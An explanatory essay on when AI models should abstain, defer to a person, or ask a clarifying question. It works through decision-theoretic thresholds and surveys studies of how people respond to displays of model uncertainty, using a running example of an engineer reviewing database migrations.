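A model can decline to answer, ask a question, or pass the case to a person or a stronger model, instead of giving the engineer 32 probabilities to sort through. Each of these also takes someone's time, so it is worth doing only when it prevents a larger loss.

### When declining is better than answering

In selective prediction, a system abstains when its confidence is too low. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to Chow's work on optical character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule determines when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a smudged one instead of guessing.

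Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering scores on average

p − (1 − p)λ

This is above zero when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore answer if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is 1, 75% sure when it is 3, and 90% sure when it is 9.

The engineer's decision has the same form. Compared with checking, approving a reversible migration saves 1 hour and approving an irreversible one loses 19, so λ is 19 and the model should vouch for the rollback only if it is at least 95% sure. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) restates the rule as a loss of 1 for an abstention and 1/(1 − t) for an error, where *t* is the confidence threshold. At 95%, these losses are 1 and 20, which match the hours in the engineer's table. By abstaining, the model therefore applies the action threshold on the engineer's behalf.

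Abstaining works only if the model applies the right threshold. An engineer will run the check whether she reads that the risk is 10% or that the model can't vouch for the rollback. But a colleague whose check takes ten hours, and whose threshold is therefore 50%, should approve at 10%, and an abstention leaves out the number he needs to decide that. A probability is more useful if several people with different stakes will read the same report.

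### Putting the risky answers last

Raising the confidence threshold lowers a system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, and usually lowers its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

The area under this curve summarises how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and lower values are better. It is calculated by ranking the answers from most to least confident, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging these rates. If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.20. If both wrong answers come last, the average falls to 0.13, although the model still gets three of the five questions right.

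Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this measure into a training reward in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Like CARE, the method from Rodriguez and Rohrbach, theirs scores answers relative to each other. It pools 1,536 attempts at various questions, ranks them by stated confidence, then rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones by amounts that grow with confidence rank. In a pool of five, the amount would be 0.2 for the least confident answer and 2.28 for the most confident, so a confident mistake would be penalised about eleven times as heavily as a hesitant one.

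Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA with the new reward had an area of 0.44 on that set, compared with 0.51 with the Brier penalty and 0.56 when trained for correctness alone. Its calibration error was much worse, at 0.24 against 0.05 with the Brier penalty. On unfamiliar questions, the area was 0.41 with the new reward, 0.46 with the Brier penalty and 0.44 with no training. As in the tests by Rodriguez and Rohrbach, good calibration didn't lead to good selection.

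Luo and colleagues also simulated a deployment on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which these models got 57% to 59% right. They used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold at which at least 75% of the accepted answers would be right, then applied it to the other half. The model with the new reward answered 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions and got 78.9% of those right (about 30 of 38). The model with the Brier penalty answered 1.4% and got 72.2% right (about 13 of 18), so one more right answer would have put it above the 75% target. The low coverage is clearer than the difference between the methods. A hospital using either model would still have to answer at least 97% of the questions itself, though a stronger model could cover more.

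### Weighing the model's errors against a person's

Handing a case over helps only if the person who receives it will do better than the model. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that learning to defer, an approach it credits to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), extends selective prediction by considering the expert's performance as well as the model's.

So far, the engineer's check has caught every irreversible migration. Suppose instead that it catches a share *h* of them. If the check takes *c* hours and a missed fault wastes *L*, handing over is worthwhile when the risk is above

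c / (h × L)

If a check takes one hour and a missed fault loses 20 hours, the check is worth doing when the risk of a fault is above 5% if it catches every fault, or above 6.25% if it catches 80% of them. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If an hour of review caught faults at that rate, it would be worth doing only above a 37% risk. A glance at a permission prompt takes far less than an hour, so it can be worthwhile at lower risks, but it prevents few of the losses.

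A system that decides when to hand over a question has to compare the model's accuracy with the human's case by case. Suppose the model is right on 80% of questions about an unusual database system, and the engineer, who has never used it, would be right on 60%. A system that used only the model's 20% error rate might hand these questions to the engineer and get worse answers.

Fanconi and van der Schaar built a cascade with two models and a human expert. It works in these steps:

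- A small model answers the question, and either it or a larger model judges whether the answer is correct.
- The software converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in that judgement into a calibrated confidence, using 100 questions with known answers. It also computes an uncertainty score for the judgement.
- If the uncertainty is too high, the question goes to the expert.
- Otherwise, the system accepts the small model's answer if the confidence is above a threshold, and has the larger model answer afresh if it isn't.
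- The larger model's answer goes to the user unless its own uncertainty is too high, in which case the expert takes over.

The thresholds are chosen to minimise a single measure of risk:

P(error without abstention) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(abstention)

The weights λ_c and λ_a penalize computing and the expert's involvement. On general science and medical exam questions, the cascade was more accurate than a single model in most cases and also reduced costs.

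The formula has no term for the expert's mistakes. The system treats the expert's answers as correct and uses them to adjust its thresholds, which is reasonable for exam questions but not when the expert is a tired engineer. The larger model also has no confidence threshold, so the system can pass on an answer whose confidence score indicates it is probably wrong, as long as the uncertainty score is low. An engineer would want such a case handed over.

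### How often models guess

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess when they can't answer. In October 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. It measures this guessing as a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest rate, 4%.

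Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 67. These figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and about 9% were abstentions, so even the most accurate model gave wrong answers more often than it abstained.

This policy may be reasonable under that score. An error loses one point, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% sure. With the engineer's penalty of 19, however, the same responses would score −149 per hundred questions (79 − 19 × 12), while a model that always abstained would score 0.

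Much of the incentive to guess comes from how developers compare models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular benchmarks score answers only as right or wrong, which favours guessing just as the usual training reward does.

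### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when they are. They tested this on four leading models of late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The prompts offered a reward for abstaining that corresponded to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for errors. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

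The same experiment tested a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would discourage developers from adopting it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty.

Other tests found even less response. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school arithmetic, medical questions and graduate-level science, with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions while getting more than 10% wrong. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also found that abstention rates barely changed, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of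 very hard questions that the models mostly got wrong. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The disagreement may come from the questions, since a model may detect that it lacks an obscure fact more easily than it detects a flaw in its reasoning. These two studies also stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, while Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly in their prompts. But they got similar results in a small trial with penalties, so the wording may not explain much.

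The wording of a prompt can also affect how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on trivia and facts of varying obscurity. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. A model that abstains often in a high-stakes setting may therefore be responding to the form of the prompt rather than to the stakes. An engineering team could check by changing only the stated penalty for a mistake and seeing whether the abstention rate changes.

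A model can state its confidence and leave ordinary software to apply the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested this on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 and above. It raised the average score of all ten models, for example from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high. Moon recalibrated the confidence scores before applying the threshold, but a recalibration fitted to one set of questions did worse on another at the 75% threshold than the "I abstain" instruction. The team would need to fit the recalibration to its own past migrations and then set the threshold at 95%.

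Training can also build the penalty into the model. Mohamadi and colleagues rewarded a four-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. On hard mathematics problems, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. With a penalty of 10 for each wrong answer, the score rises from about −25 to 35 per hundred problems. But they had to train a separate model for each penalty, because a single model that read the penalty from its prompt responded only weakly to it. A smaller model trained on logic puzzles learned to always abstain when λ was 20, which is close to the engineer's 19.

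The researchers also used abstentions to route problems, starting with the most cautious model and passing each problem to less cautious ones until one answered. On the mathematics problems, this reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, close to the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 samples. The last model in the chain had no penalty for errors, so it answered nearly everything that reached it, and an overseer might prefer to put a person in its place.

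### Where the doubt comes from

Abstaining treats all doubts alike, but some have a better remedy. The migration could involve three sources of doubt:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A vague request | "Make sure we can undo this" could refer to the structure of the tables or to their data as well | Ask the engineer |
| Missing knowledge | The files in the prompt don't show whether last night's backup finished | Read the backup log or run the check |
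| Chance | The time a rollback takes depends on how busy the database is | Give a range, such as 10 to 40 minutes |

The wrong remedy wastes effort. If the model asks the engineer whether the backup finished, the engineer, who is busier, has to check instead. If it searches the files for what "undo" means, it may find nothing, because only the engineer knows what they meant. Searching also can't reveal how many customers will be online during a rollback that may never happen.

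The usual division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic doesn't reliably show what a model should do about it. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division stops working when a model converses with a user. A vague request looks like aleatoric uncertainty, which is supposed to be irreducible, because more training data wouldn't make the request clearer. But asking the user one question can remove the uncertainty. Uncertainty that looks epistemic, as if the model only lacked knowledge, can also turn out to be irreducible if a search doesn't settle it.

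Kirchhof and colleagues also show that researchers' definitions contradict each other. Suppose a model has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, but it can't tell which. By one definition, its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum, because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely. By another, it is close to zero, because only two hypotheses remain out of infinitely many. Measurements don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty well either. In experiments they cite by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

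Repeated sampling has the same limitation. The ten migration reports could split nine to one on rollback because the request was vague or because the backup log was missing, and the entropy would be 0.47 bits either way. A more promising test is to add the information suspected to be missing to the prompt and sample again. In the experiment by Kossen and colleagues, semantic entropy fell sharply when the prompt included a passage with the answer. If the reports agree once the prompt includes the backup log, missing knowledge was probably the cause.

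Agents can often try to resolve a doubt themselves before involving anyone. At a 10% risk, a definite answer about rollback is worth up to 54 minutes of the engineer's time, and the agent can read a log without using any of that time. It then needs to report only the doubt that remains. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that a model should at that point explain why it is uncertain, what the options are and what information would help, instead of giving only a number.

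A model can also deal with the remaining doubt by making a vaguer claim. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme sample many answers, group them by meaning, and start from the most common one. They gradually add similar answers and have a model write a claim that covers the whole set. They use questions with known answers to determine how large the set must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. For example, a model unsure whether the largest US city is Los Angeles or New York can answer that it is on the coast.

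A vaguer claim would suit the slow query, since the model could report that the database is choosing an inefficient way to find the rows, which covers both causes. It wouldn't help with rollback, because a claim that covers both "can" and "cannot" gives no information. Even for the query, it would be more useful to the engineer than to the colleague who has to choose a remedy.

### Working out whether to ask

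A question takes the user's time, so a model shouldn't ask one merely because a request is vague. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the value-of-information formula to an agent's choice between asking a clarifying question and committing to an action.

Let θ stand for what the user wants, b(θ) for the agent's probabilities over the possibilities, and U(θ, a) for how well action *a* would serve a user who wants θ. The value of acting immediately is

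V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For a possible question *q*, the agent considers each reply *y* that the user might give and the updated probabilities b_y that would follow. If the question costs the user *c*, its net value is

Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b) − c

The language model assigns a probability to each possible intent, predicts how a user with each intent would reply, and revises the probabilities after each simulated reply. To keep this manageable, the agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates the probabilities using the real reply, and repeats until no question has a positive net value or it reaches a limit.

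Suppose an agent is preparing the migration and has to interpret "make sure we can undo this". It can write a quick script that restores only the structure of the tables, or take two hours to copy the data as well. If the engineer wanted the data and gets only the script, the team loses ten hours. With a 30% chance that the engineer means the data, the script would lose the team 3 hours on average, while the copy would take 2, so the agent would make the copy if it couldn't ask. If it asked first, it would need the copy only 30% of the time, which averages 0.6 hours. Asking would therefore save 1.4 hours on average, much more than the five minutes it takes the engineer to answer. If the chance were only 1%, asking would save 0.08 hours, or just under five minutes, so the agent should write the script without asking.

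Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one task, a version of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or one of 15 diseases for 10 points. In others, it recommended flights to users with hidden preferences, or shopped from requests with details removed. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one setting of the guessing game, where each question deducted 0.01 points, it scored 14.14, while the best confidence threshold scored 11.49.

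A further comparison on the guessing game with Gemini shows where the method fails:

| Cost per question | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (ask nothing) | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better by asking nothing. This shouldn't happen on average if its probabilities are accurate, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty. The model most likely overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues did find its probabilities less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and diseases accounted for most of the points.

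The method also looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it can ask too few questions. Suppose that rollback needs both a finished backup and a compatible software version, and that each has an independent 10% chance of being absent. The total risk is 19%, so the engineer will check. Confirming just one of them leaves a 10% risk, which still calls for the check, so neither question has any value alone. But there is an 81% chance that both are present, and confirming this would make the check unnecessary. The two questions together are therefore worth 0.81 hours, yet the agent would ask neither.

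Dong and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question, although they describe it as having no parameters to tune. Their experiments fixed both in advance, along with the available actions and questions, and kept the penalty the same however many questions the agent had already asked. The tests of permission prompts suggest that a constant penalty doesn't fit real interruptions, since people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A tenth question may get a less careful answer than the first even if it takes just as long.

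### What the Model Spec asks for

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contains a similar test without the arithmetic. Its overview tells a model to work out which of its actions depend on guesses about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". This is meant to reduce the risk that the model misunderstands its task, as when an assistant responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. An action depends on such a guess if a different reading of the request would make another action better, and a question has value in the formula for the same reason.

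The overview treats mistakes in carrying out a task separately, and its remedies for them include expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. This roughly matches the division of uncertainty by source, in which the model asks questions when a request is vague and reports doubt when its knowledge has gaps.

The words "as appropriate" leave open how heavily to weigh an interruption against the risk of a mistake, but the Model Spec adds that agents should take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In the formula, the loss from misreading a request is large for such actions, so asking can be worthwhile even when a misreading is unlikely. If the agent can undo a step in a few seconds, it can usually go ahead and let the engineer correct it.

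## What do people do when they are shown a model's uncertainty?

A warning about rollback saves the engineer time only if the engineer reads it, understands it and runs the check. Researchers have tried several ways of showing people a model's uncertainty. The displays often changed how much people relied on the model or how often they checked its answers, but they improved people's decisions much less often.

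### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with a written response from GPT-4o-mini. The participants had university degrees but didn't work in medicine. They could follow links in the response or search the web before answering. The model was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone got the same responses, but each of four groups of 48 had a different display:

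- The first group saw no uncertainty.
- The second saw a bar showing how uncertain the model said it was about the whole response.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score.
- The fourth saw the response with words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
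|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The word-level display significantly raised agreement. The other two displays did not significantly change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

Word-level shading didn't improve accuracy because it raised people's agreement with the model about equally whether the model was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Half of the responses were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. If the model had been right 90% of the time, the same shift would have added almost five correct answers per hundred, but only because people would have agreed more often with a model that was usually right. The size of the shift is uncertain,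 since a table in the paper gives the baseline agreement with wrong answers as 47.2% instead of 51.7%.

The step-level display reduced checking. People clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a display, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Fewer checks would be an improvement if people skipped the right answers and kept checking the wrong ones, and there was some sign of this. With the step-level display, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without a display showed no significant difference. The better-aimed checks didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were so hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got half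 of the answers wrong.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty for the whole answer, each argument or each word, because each display also used a different way of estimating uncertainty. The model stated the scores for the whole answer and for the arguments when asked, and the researchers then adjusted the argument scores. The shading on words came from token probabilities, which mix doubt about meaning with the choice between synonyms. The displays also looked very different, and a diagram of arguments might discourage checking even without any scores on it. Villavicencio and colleagues defend using different estimation methods on the grounds that each level calls for its own in practice, which does make the comparison of the three displays realistic.

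Highlighting also did poorly in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared three ways of helping people rely on a language model appropriately. Highlighting uncertain text had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the system. Only one of the three, a disclaimer about relying on the model, improved appropriate reliance, and only on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

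### Hedges that made people more careful

Hedged phrasing has had better results. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight medical questions of the same kind. Most participants also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Half of these answers were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

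| Group | Same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the model and raised their accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these weren't statistically significant.

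However, the researchers had assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate when an answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. When an answer was hedged, people in this group reported using the AI's answer less often (57.4% of the time instead of 73.2%) and searching the web more often (34.1% instead of 23.0%).

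Such caution helps when the AI is wrong half the time. The people with no AI did best, and they were also faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for those who saw unhedged answers. But only one in a hundred of the engineer's migrations is irreversible. If a model hedged at random on half of 100 migrations and the engineer checked every hedged one, the checks would take 50 hours and save only 10. First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale.

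Readers also differ in what they take a hedge to mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Their interpretation also depends on how serious the outcome is. In one experiment described in the review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. An engineer might therefore think "possibly irreversible" more likely than "possibly a missing index" even if the chances were the same. This makes people more cautious about serious faults, but it means they count the severity twice, once in the probability and again in the hours lost.

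Numbers are less ambiguous, although Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat round ones as approximate. That interpretation is appropriate for a figure of 10% based on ten reports. Graphics don't seem to be reliable either. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), a review of research on trust in AI, describes a comparison in which intelligence analysts responded slightly more to verbal probabilities than to visual ones but were inconsistent with every format.

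### Telling people where the doubt comes from

A model could also show people why it is uncertain. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people respond differently to uncertainty from chance and uncertainty from ignorance. In the first of two experiments, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from an AI, and then revised their estimates. Half learned that the width of the range reflected natural variation in prices, and half that it reflected gaps in the AI's knowledge. Both groups had a tutorial and had to pass a test on it.

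The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first guess to the AI's estimate that the person moves. Someone who starts at $200,000, receives advice of $240,000 and settles on $230,000 has a weight of 0.75. People relied less on wider ranges, but the stated cause of the uncertainty made no significant difference, despite a weak trend towards a stronger reaction when the cause was ignorance (p = 0.08). Reliance depended far more on whether a person's first guess already lay inside the AI's range, since those people had little reason to change their guess.

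In the second experiment, another 80 people saw either a range alone or a range with separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for each source of uncertainty. The average weight was 0.48 with the range alone and 0.45 with the separate ratings, which isn't a significant difference. People did rely less on the AI when either rating was high. An exploratory analysis also found that they rejected the advice outright more often when high uncertainty from chance appeared separately.

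The source of the uncertainty may still matter when people can act on it. The participants couldn't collect more sales data or wait for the market to settle, and the range already showed how far off the AI might be. An engineer, however, could send the model a backup log that it hasn't seen. Holstein and colleagues also measured reliance rather than the quality of decisions, and 80 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

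### Ranking the doubts in a long answer

Readers of long answers also have to choose what to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks doubtful passages, lists them in order of priority, and explains what might be wrong with each one and how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same estimates, which came from the model's internal signals while it wrote the text.

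Eighteen people used each display once, on different texts about people, historical events or science. They had to prepare the text for a teammate but could check only five items.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items with no error | 1.75 of 5 | 0.13 of 5 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate | 2.75 of 5 | 3.59 of 5 |
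| Mental demand | 5.56 of 7 | 3.94 of 7 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in correct judgements. With U-Lens, nearly every check concerned a real error, yet people still misjudged more than a quarter of the items. Directing overseers to faults is therefore not enough to ensure that they judge correctly, as the tests of permission prompts also suggested.

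Participants valued having a place to start. One said the sentence labels didn't show what the system doubted about a sentence. But eight of the 18 thought the explanations were repetitive or contained too much information, and one wanted mainly the reason for the doubt. Six worried that jumping between marked passages fragmented their reading. Some read unmarked text less carefully, while one did extra work to make sure the system hadn't missed anything important.

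The study is small, and U-Lens changed several things at once, including the ranking, the explanations and the size of the marked passages. U-Lens ranks most items only by the estimated probability that the passage lacks factual support. This works when all errors count equally but not when some matter more, a limitation this task couldn't reveal. In the migration report, this ranking would put the cause of the slow query above the rollback.

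### Forecasts, vehicles and alerts

In a study of weather forecasts, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who must either pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if they ice over. Like the engineer, the manager has two options and an action threshold. Across three experiments, people who received probabilities along with the temperature forecast made better decisions, taking precautions more often when they were justified and less often when they weren't. They also trusted the forecast more. Advice about whether to salt did not improve decisions on its own, but advice combined with a probability gave the best results.

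Operators of several unmanned vehicles also benefited from more information. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave them a software agent that recommended plans and was wrong on three of every eight missions. The operators performed better as the display added the agent's reasoning and then its projections and uncertainty, with no increase in workload or response time. The display added the projections and uncertainty together, so the benefit might not have come from the uncertainty. Dreslin and Baweja describe a study of experts who classified difficult cases. When an AI flagged cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for each classification, the experts reviewed significantly more of the contentious cases. In another study they cite, people lost less trust in an AI after a failure if it had disclosed its uncertainty.

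In the study by Ancker and colleagues, by contrast, each additional reminder per visit made clinicians 30% less likely to accept any one of them. If a caveat about the slow query reduced the engineer's chance of acting on the rollback warning by the same proportion, the engineer would lose 0.3 hours on average, since heeding the warning saves an hour. Reading the caveat might take ten seconds, so nearly all of the harm would come from its effect on the rollback warning. The analogy is loose, because a clinician who has seen thousands of reminders may respond differently from an engineer who reads one report.

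The results that favour showing more come mostly from tasks where the information was about the one decision people had to make, as with the chance of ice. Those that favour showing less come from displays that spread people's attention over many words, sentences or reminders. U-Lens did both, showing people fewer doubts than the sentence labels did but telling them more about each one. This suggests that an engineer would do better with one probability for the rollback and a short reason than with a confidence label on every sentence of the report.

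### Useless information and unused information

When a display of a model's uncertainty doesn't improve decisions, either the information couldn't have helped or people didn't use it well. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of evidence occurs with each outcome.

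They consider a person who can follow either their own first judgement or an AI's recommendation. The *rational baseline*, R₀, is the average payoff from always following whichever of the two is better overall. The *rational benchmark*, R, is the average payoff from making the best choice in each case, given all the evidence available. The difference is the most that the combination could add:

Δ = R − R₀

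If Δ is close to zero, as when flags leave every risk below the engineer's threshold, the evidence was useless for this decision, and no training or redesign of the display would have helped. If Δ is large but people's actual payoff, B, is no better than the baseline, people failed to use useful evidence.

Guo and colleagues then divide the failure into two parts. They calculate the payoff Rₘ of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real people did but can choose the best cases in which to do so:

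reliance loss = (R − Rₘ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B)/Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The same accounting works for checks. In the earlier example, checking only the eight flagged migrations, of which 10% are irreversible, cuts the loss from 20 hours to 12, so the flags can save up to 8 hours. Three teams receive the same flags:

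| What the team does | Hours lost | Fewest hours possible with as many checks | Loss from the number of checks | Loss from checking the wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks four of the flagged migrations | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Checks eight migrations at random | 26.4 | 12 | 0 | 14.4 |
| Checks all hundred | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |

Dividing the last two columns by 8 gives the reliance loss and the discrimination loss. The team that checks four trusts its approvals too much and might benefit from a rule requiring it to check flagged migrations. The team that checks at random makes the right number of checks, so urging it to be more careful would make things worse. It needs to notice the flags or understand what they mean. The third team needs to learn how rare irreversible migrations are.

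Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. The AI was so much better at this than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining their judgments with the AI's. Even so, telling people how accurate the AI was did more to help them decide when to follow it than showing them a heatmap of important words.

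The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used LSAT questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. Most of the loss came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have recovered little, but a display that separated its likely mistakes from its likely successes could have recovered much more.

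In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. They were better at estimating the probability than at making the yes-or-no prediction. As with language models that had to decide whether to abstain, it might help to leave the threshold to software. For example, an engineer could enter the risk in a form that works out whether to run the check.

The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. If each hotel review appears only once, researchers can't estimate from the data how often similar reviews are fake, and treating every outcome as predictable overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do. Guo and colleagues used this optimistic benchmark for their main results, but their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together.

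### What a signal adds to what the reader knows

A warning can be accurate and relevant but still add nothing, because the reader already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this with what they call *agent-complementary information value*. If *D* stands for a person's own decisions and *V* for a new signal, such as a model's warnings, the value is

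ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the person's decisions, and R(D and V) is the payoff of one who also sees the signal. The method doesn't require asking people what they know, because any information they use should show up in their decisions. For example, an engineer who checks every migration that deletes a column shows that they already take deleted columns into account.

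Suppose that, in every hundred migrations, four delete a column and another four have a doubtful backup. Each of these eight has a 10% chance of being irreversible, and the other 92 together include an average of 0.2 irreversible migrations. The engineer already checks the four that delete a column. One model flags deleted columns, and another flags doubtful backups.

| Information available | Expected hours lost |
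|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Either model's flags alone | 16 |
| The engineer's own checks | 16 |
| The engineer's checks and flags for deleted columns | 16 |
| The engineer's checks and flags for doubtful backups | 12 |

The two models are equally accurate, and each is worth 4 hours to someone who knows nothing about the migrations. For this engineer, the flags for doubtful backups are still worth the full 4 hours, but the flags for deleted columns add nothing to what the engineer already does. A newcomer who overlooks deleted columns would find both kinds of flag useful. This comparison quantifies the "would" in OpenAI's rule of thumb.

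Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people who estimated house prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They trained two AI models with nearly the same average error, 14.3% and 14.5%. One used only features that people could understand, such as the year of construction. The other also used two features disguised with labels like "Feature X", so its predictions contained information that people couldn't work out for themselves. By the researchers' measure, the second model could reduce error by 4.6 percentage points beyond what people's own guesses allowed, compared with 2.0 for the first.

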